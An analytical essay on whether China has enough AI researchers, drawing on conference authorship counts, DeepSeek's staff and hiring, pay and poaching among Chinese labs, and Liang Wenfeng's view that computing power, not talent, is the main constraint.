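Nine of the ten universities where NeurIPS 2025 authors most often took their first degree are Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, but none of them dominates. Tsinghua University in Beijing, the largest supplier, educated only 4 percent of the authors in The Economist's sample, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the largest American supplier. Even if all nine had matched Tsinghua, they would have supplied about 36 percent of the authors. Chinese universities together supplied 51 percent, so at least 15 percent of all authors, or about three in ten of those educated in China, came from Chinese universities outside the top ten. The true share is probably much higher, since the other eight are unlikely to have all matched Tsinghua.

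Published research is more concentrated. Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's count of papers at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading AI conference. Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities took the first four places. Tsinghua had 332 of the more than 5,000 accepted papers, about twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. Among the 50 most productive institutions, those in mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the total. The ranking doesn't show how much research is done at smaller institutions outside the top 50. But even Tsinghua contributed to at most about one in 15 of the accepted papers.

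KrASIA reported that Tsinghua was again the most common affiliation at NeurIPS 2025, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every accepted paper and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the field's three hubs. The research is therefore more concentrated by city than by university, which if anything helps a new laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai find staff.

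DeepSeek seems to have recruited from a narrower range of universities than the conference authors attended. In Allen's list of its leading researchers, 13 of the 23 graduate degrees came from Peking University (nine) or Tsinghua (four). Beihang, Nanjing, Wuhan and Zhejiang universities also appear. The first degrees are more varied, and one came from the Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, a little-known provincial college. Only four of the first degrees came from Peking University, so several of its nine graduate degrees probably went to people who had first studied elsewhere. OpenAlex covers more of the staff than Allen could trace, but each time it confuses two people with the same name, it can add a university where nobody at DeepSeek studied.

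A count of doctorates would miss most of the people DeepSeek hires. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026) reports that of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of DeepSeek's models, over 70 percent had only a bachelor's or master's degree and over 70 percent were under 30. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View* counts 596 people with papers at top AI conferences who finished a doctorate in China in 2025, though this is only a rough guide because the site infers graduation years without explaining how. If three in ten members of a 150-person team have doctorates, the team needs 45 of them. One year's graduates could then supply the doctorates for 13 such teams, provided they were all good enough.

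### The top 2 percent

The United States had a clear lead in elite researchers at the last headcount. MacroPolo described America in 2023 as "far and away the leading destination" for this group, roughly the top 2 percent of the field. It gave the shares only in charts, and EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* puts the American share at 57 percent based on them. In the same survey, American institutions employed 42 percent of the wider top-tier group, so the figures for all NeurIPS authors made China look closer to America than it was in elite research.

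Those researchers had papers at the December 2022 conference, so the figure is now four years old. Newer measures count papers instead of people. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. One of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 had a lead author from Qwen, the team that builds Alibaba's language models. One productive team can write several of the 100 most-cited papers, so China doesn't necessarily have 41 percent of the top researchers. But with that many papers, China's best work is unlikely to come from only one or two exceptional groups.

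### Other Chinese laboratories

Alibaba released more notable AI models than DeepSeek in 2025, according to a list used by Stanford HAI. The research group Epoch AI keeps the list and selects models for technical advances, historical significance or citations. For 2025, it includes 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. Of the Chinese models, Alibaba released 11, DeepSeek four, and ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai three each.

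DeepSeek also no longer has the best Chinese model that anyone can download. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all such models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models on public release.

These firms raise the minimum number of able researchers China must have. LabIndex puts DeepSeek's research team at a little over 100 people. If the other four have teams of at least that size, the five together employ more than 500 researchers. That is still small for a large country, but DeepSeek's success alone could establish only about 100. The other firms are also evidence that several Chinese organisations can use such people well.

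Less is known about where the staff of these firms trained, and some of their leaders do not fit the homegrown pattern. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, trained in America. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, for its model-building unit, Seed, according to *AI人才3次大迁徙*, an article on three waves of job moves (Xu, 2026).

Alibaba's team looks more like DeepSeek's. A headhunter told Xu that the company's model builders were overwhelmingly campus recruits it had trained itself. From 2023 to 2025 it hired very few experienced people, apart from a group from the startup 01.AI. Campus recruits at a Chinese company have mostly studied in China, though he gave no breakdown of their degrees. If he is right, two of China's strongest laboratories grew mainly by training beginners.

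### Pay and poaching

The market for experienced people is much tighter. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that key specialists at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot with three to five years' experience routinely earn 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million) in cash and shares. A rival would have to offer a senior DeepSeek researcher at least 20 million yuan. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

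Firms have competed for small groups of people before. After Baidu released China's first answer to ChatGPT in 2023, people who had worked on the model, Ernie, could get competing offers of 2, 3 and 5 million yuan. The core algorithm team had only around a hundred members, according to a former executive. A recruiter, Zhao Jie, estimated that in 2024 other companies took 70 to 80 percent of Ernie's staff for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns from enormous quantities of text. These moves shifted experienced people between laboratories but did not add to their number.

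But employers are short of experienced people. ChinaTechNews reports that they now look almost exclusively for graduates of top universities who joined a leading laboratory straight from school and saw a project through. In 2022 hardly anyone in China, however talented, could have met that description. Someone with three years' experience in late 2026 was a beginner when DeepSeek was founding its laboratory. The supply of such people can therefore grow quickly, but only at firms with the chips and patience to train them.

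A recruiter at Bosi Talent estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. This does not necessarily mean that China has enough people for only a dozen teams, because he was describing companies that had given up building their own base models, and Xu's examples suggest they did so for commercial reasons. Baichuan, another startup, turned from general models to medical ones in 2025, and many of its pre-training staff then left. Zhao says recruitment for pre-training has fallen 30 to 40 percent from its peak. If a shortage of people were all that limited the number of laboratories, firms should have been trying to hire more of them.

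High pay could mean that able people are rare or that firms suddenly want many more of them. Pay alone doesn't show which, since American firms have offered individual researchers far more than 20 million yuan even though the AI Index ranks the United States first for AI talent.

The cost of chips partly explains these salaries. In a transcript of a meeting with DeepSeek's investors, Liang says the company would be doing very well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, mostly on computing. A researcher who made that equipment 1 percent more productive would be worth 200 million yuan, ten times the highest pay the recruiters mention. A company could sensibly pay that much for the best person available even if thousands of others were nearly as good.

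Pay for ordinary candidates would be a better sign of a general shortage, because a firm that couldn't fill its posts would have to bid for those candidates too. Companies did make offers to middling applicants during the early rush, but according to ChinaTechNews, they have since become much choosier. This counts against a general shortage, though it may also mean that companies found middling applicants to be of little use.

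### Who left DeepSeek, and who joined

Feng Yuchen (冯) follows four of DeepSeek's researchers to their next employers:

| Researcher | New employer | Joined | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi | November 2025 | Head of its MiMo model laboratory |
| Wang Bingxuan | Tencent | Late 2025 | Hunyuan model team |
| Ruan Chong | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company | January 2026 | Chief scientist |
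| Guo Daya | ByteDance | April 2026 | One of the leaders of Seed's work on AI agents |

All four stayed in China, including Wang, whom OpenAlex had placed in the United States. DeepSeek still lost people who had done important work, since Wang was a core author of its first language model and Guo was a core author of R1. If the four train colleagues at their new companies, their departure will have given China more experienced researchers.

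DeepSeek kept releasing models after Wang, Ruan and Guo left. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks all three with asterisks in its author list as former members of the team, so a name on a DeepSeek paper doesn't prove that the person still works there. By September, when *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updated the list, Lu Chengda and Chen Guanting had also gone, but many new names had appeared.

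At least 133 of the 356 DeepSeek authors in the Hoover Institution's 2026 update had not appeared in the 2025 study. Some of these recruits may work in business or data annotation. But DeepSeek grew while losing several well-known researchers, which would have been hard without other useful people to hire.

DeepSeek now wants to grow much faster. In June 2026 it advertised 33 categories of job and said it was trying to at least double the size of every department. In September the head of a new team for AI agents announced about 150 openings for engineers who work on servers and computing infrastructure. These plans suggest that DeepSeek expects to find plenty of suitable people, though it may not fill all the posts. Many of the openings are also for software engineers, product managers and designers, and China has long had many of these.

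DeepSeek has made it harder for rivals to hire its senior people by giving long-serving staff valuable share options after its first round of outside investment. Few core members have left since, and only one, very recently, left to start a company. A new competitor would struggle to hire experienced staff from DeepSeek, even if there were plenty of graduates it could train.

### Talent and computing power

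Liang himself says that China has enough talent, according to a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors. The transcript began to circulate in July 2026, some weeks after the meeting, and the Chinese financial site Gelonghui published it in full. Zhang points out in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that it is genuine.

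"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang says in Zhang's translation. He sees almost no gap in people, because Chinese researchers work in both countries and chance largely decides who goes abroad. He guesses that slightly more than half of the very cleverest leave. China also has a large population and gains many new graduates every year. In the Momentum Works translation, he says any shortage should pass within two or three years, as it did when companies first needed people to build websites.

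But Liang adds that Chinese researchers as a group trail American ones, because fewer chips mean fewer experiments to learn from. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters (the numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text) and China's at tens of billions. He estimated that training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest, not counting chips for research. By his account, Chinese researchers are as able as American ones but have had less practice, and none with models of the largest size.

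Liang had reason to play down a shortage of talent, because he was speaking to investors whose money he intended to spend on chips. He described his staff as a random group of ordinary people, which is hard to believe because DeepSeek turned away silver medallists. He also told the investors that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's one essential interest and its greatest risk. If he could easily replace his researchers, losing them would not be so dangerous. The two statements can both be true if China has many able graduates but a team takes years to learn how to build a frontier model.

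A shortage of chips can make talent look more abundant than it is. Suppose China has enough chips for 12 teams of 150 researchers, or 1,800 posts, and only 2,000 people who can do the work. Those teams could fill every post, and their directors would say that only chips were holding them back. The shortage of people would appear only when someone got enough chips for two more teams.

A limited number of jobs can make talent look scarcer than it is. If 10,000 people could do the work but there were only 1,800 posts, the other 8,200 would never train a large model. Recruiters looking for experience would pass them over and offer ever higher pay to the 1,800. High pay, constant poaching and a founder who says he has enough talent are therefore consistent with a pool of either 1,800 or 10,000. DeepSeek and Alibaba have succeeded with people straight from university, which suggests that China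 has many more able researchers than its laboratories employ. But both firms could choose among the country's best graduates, and a new laboratory would have to hire from those they had turned down.
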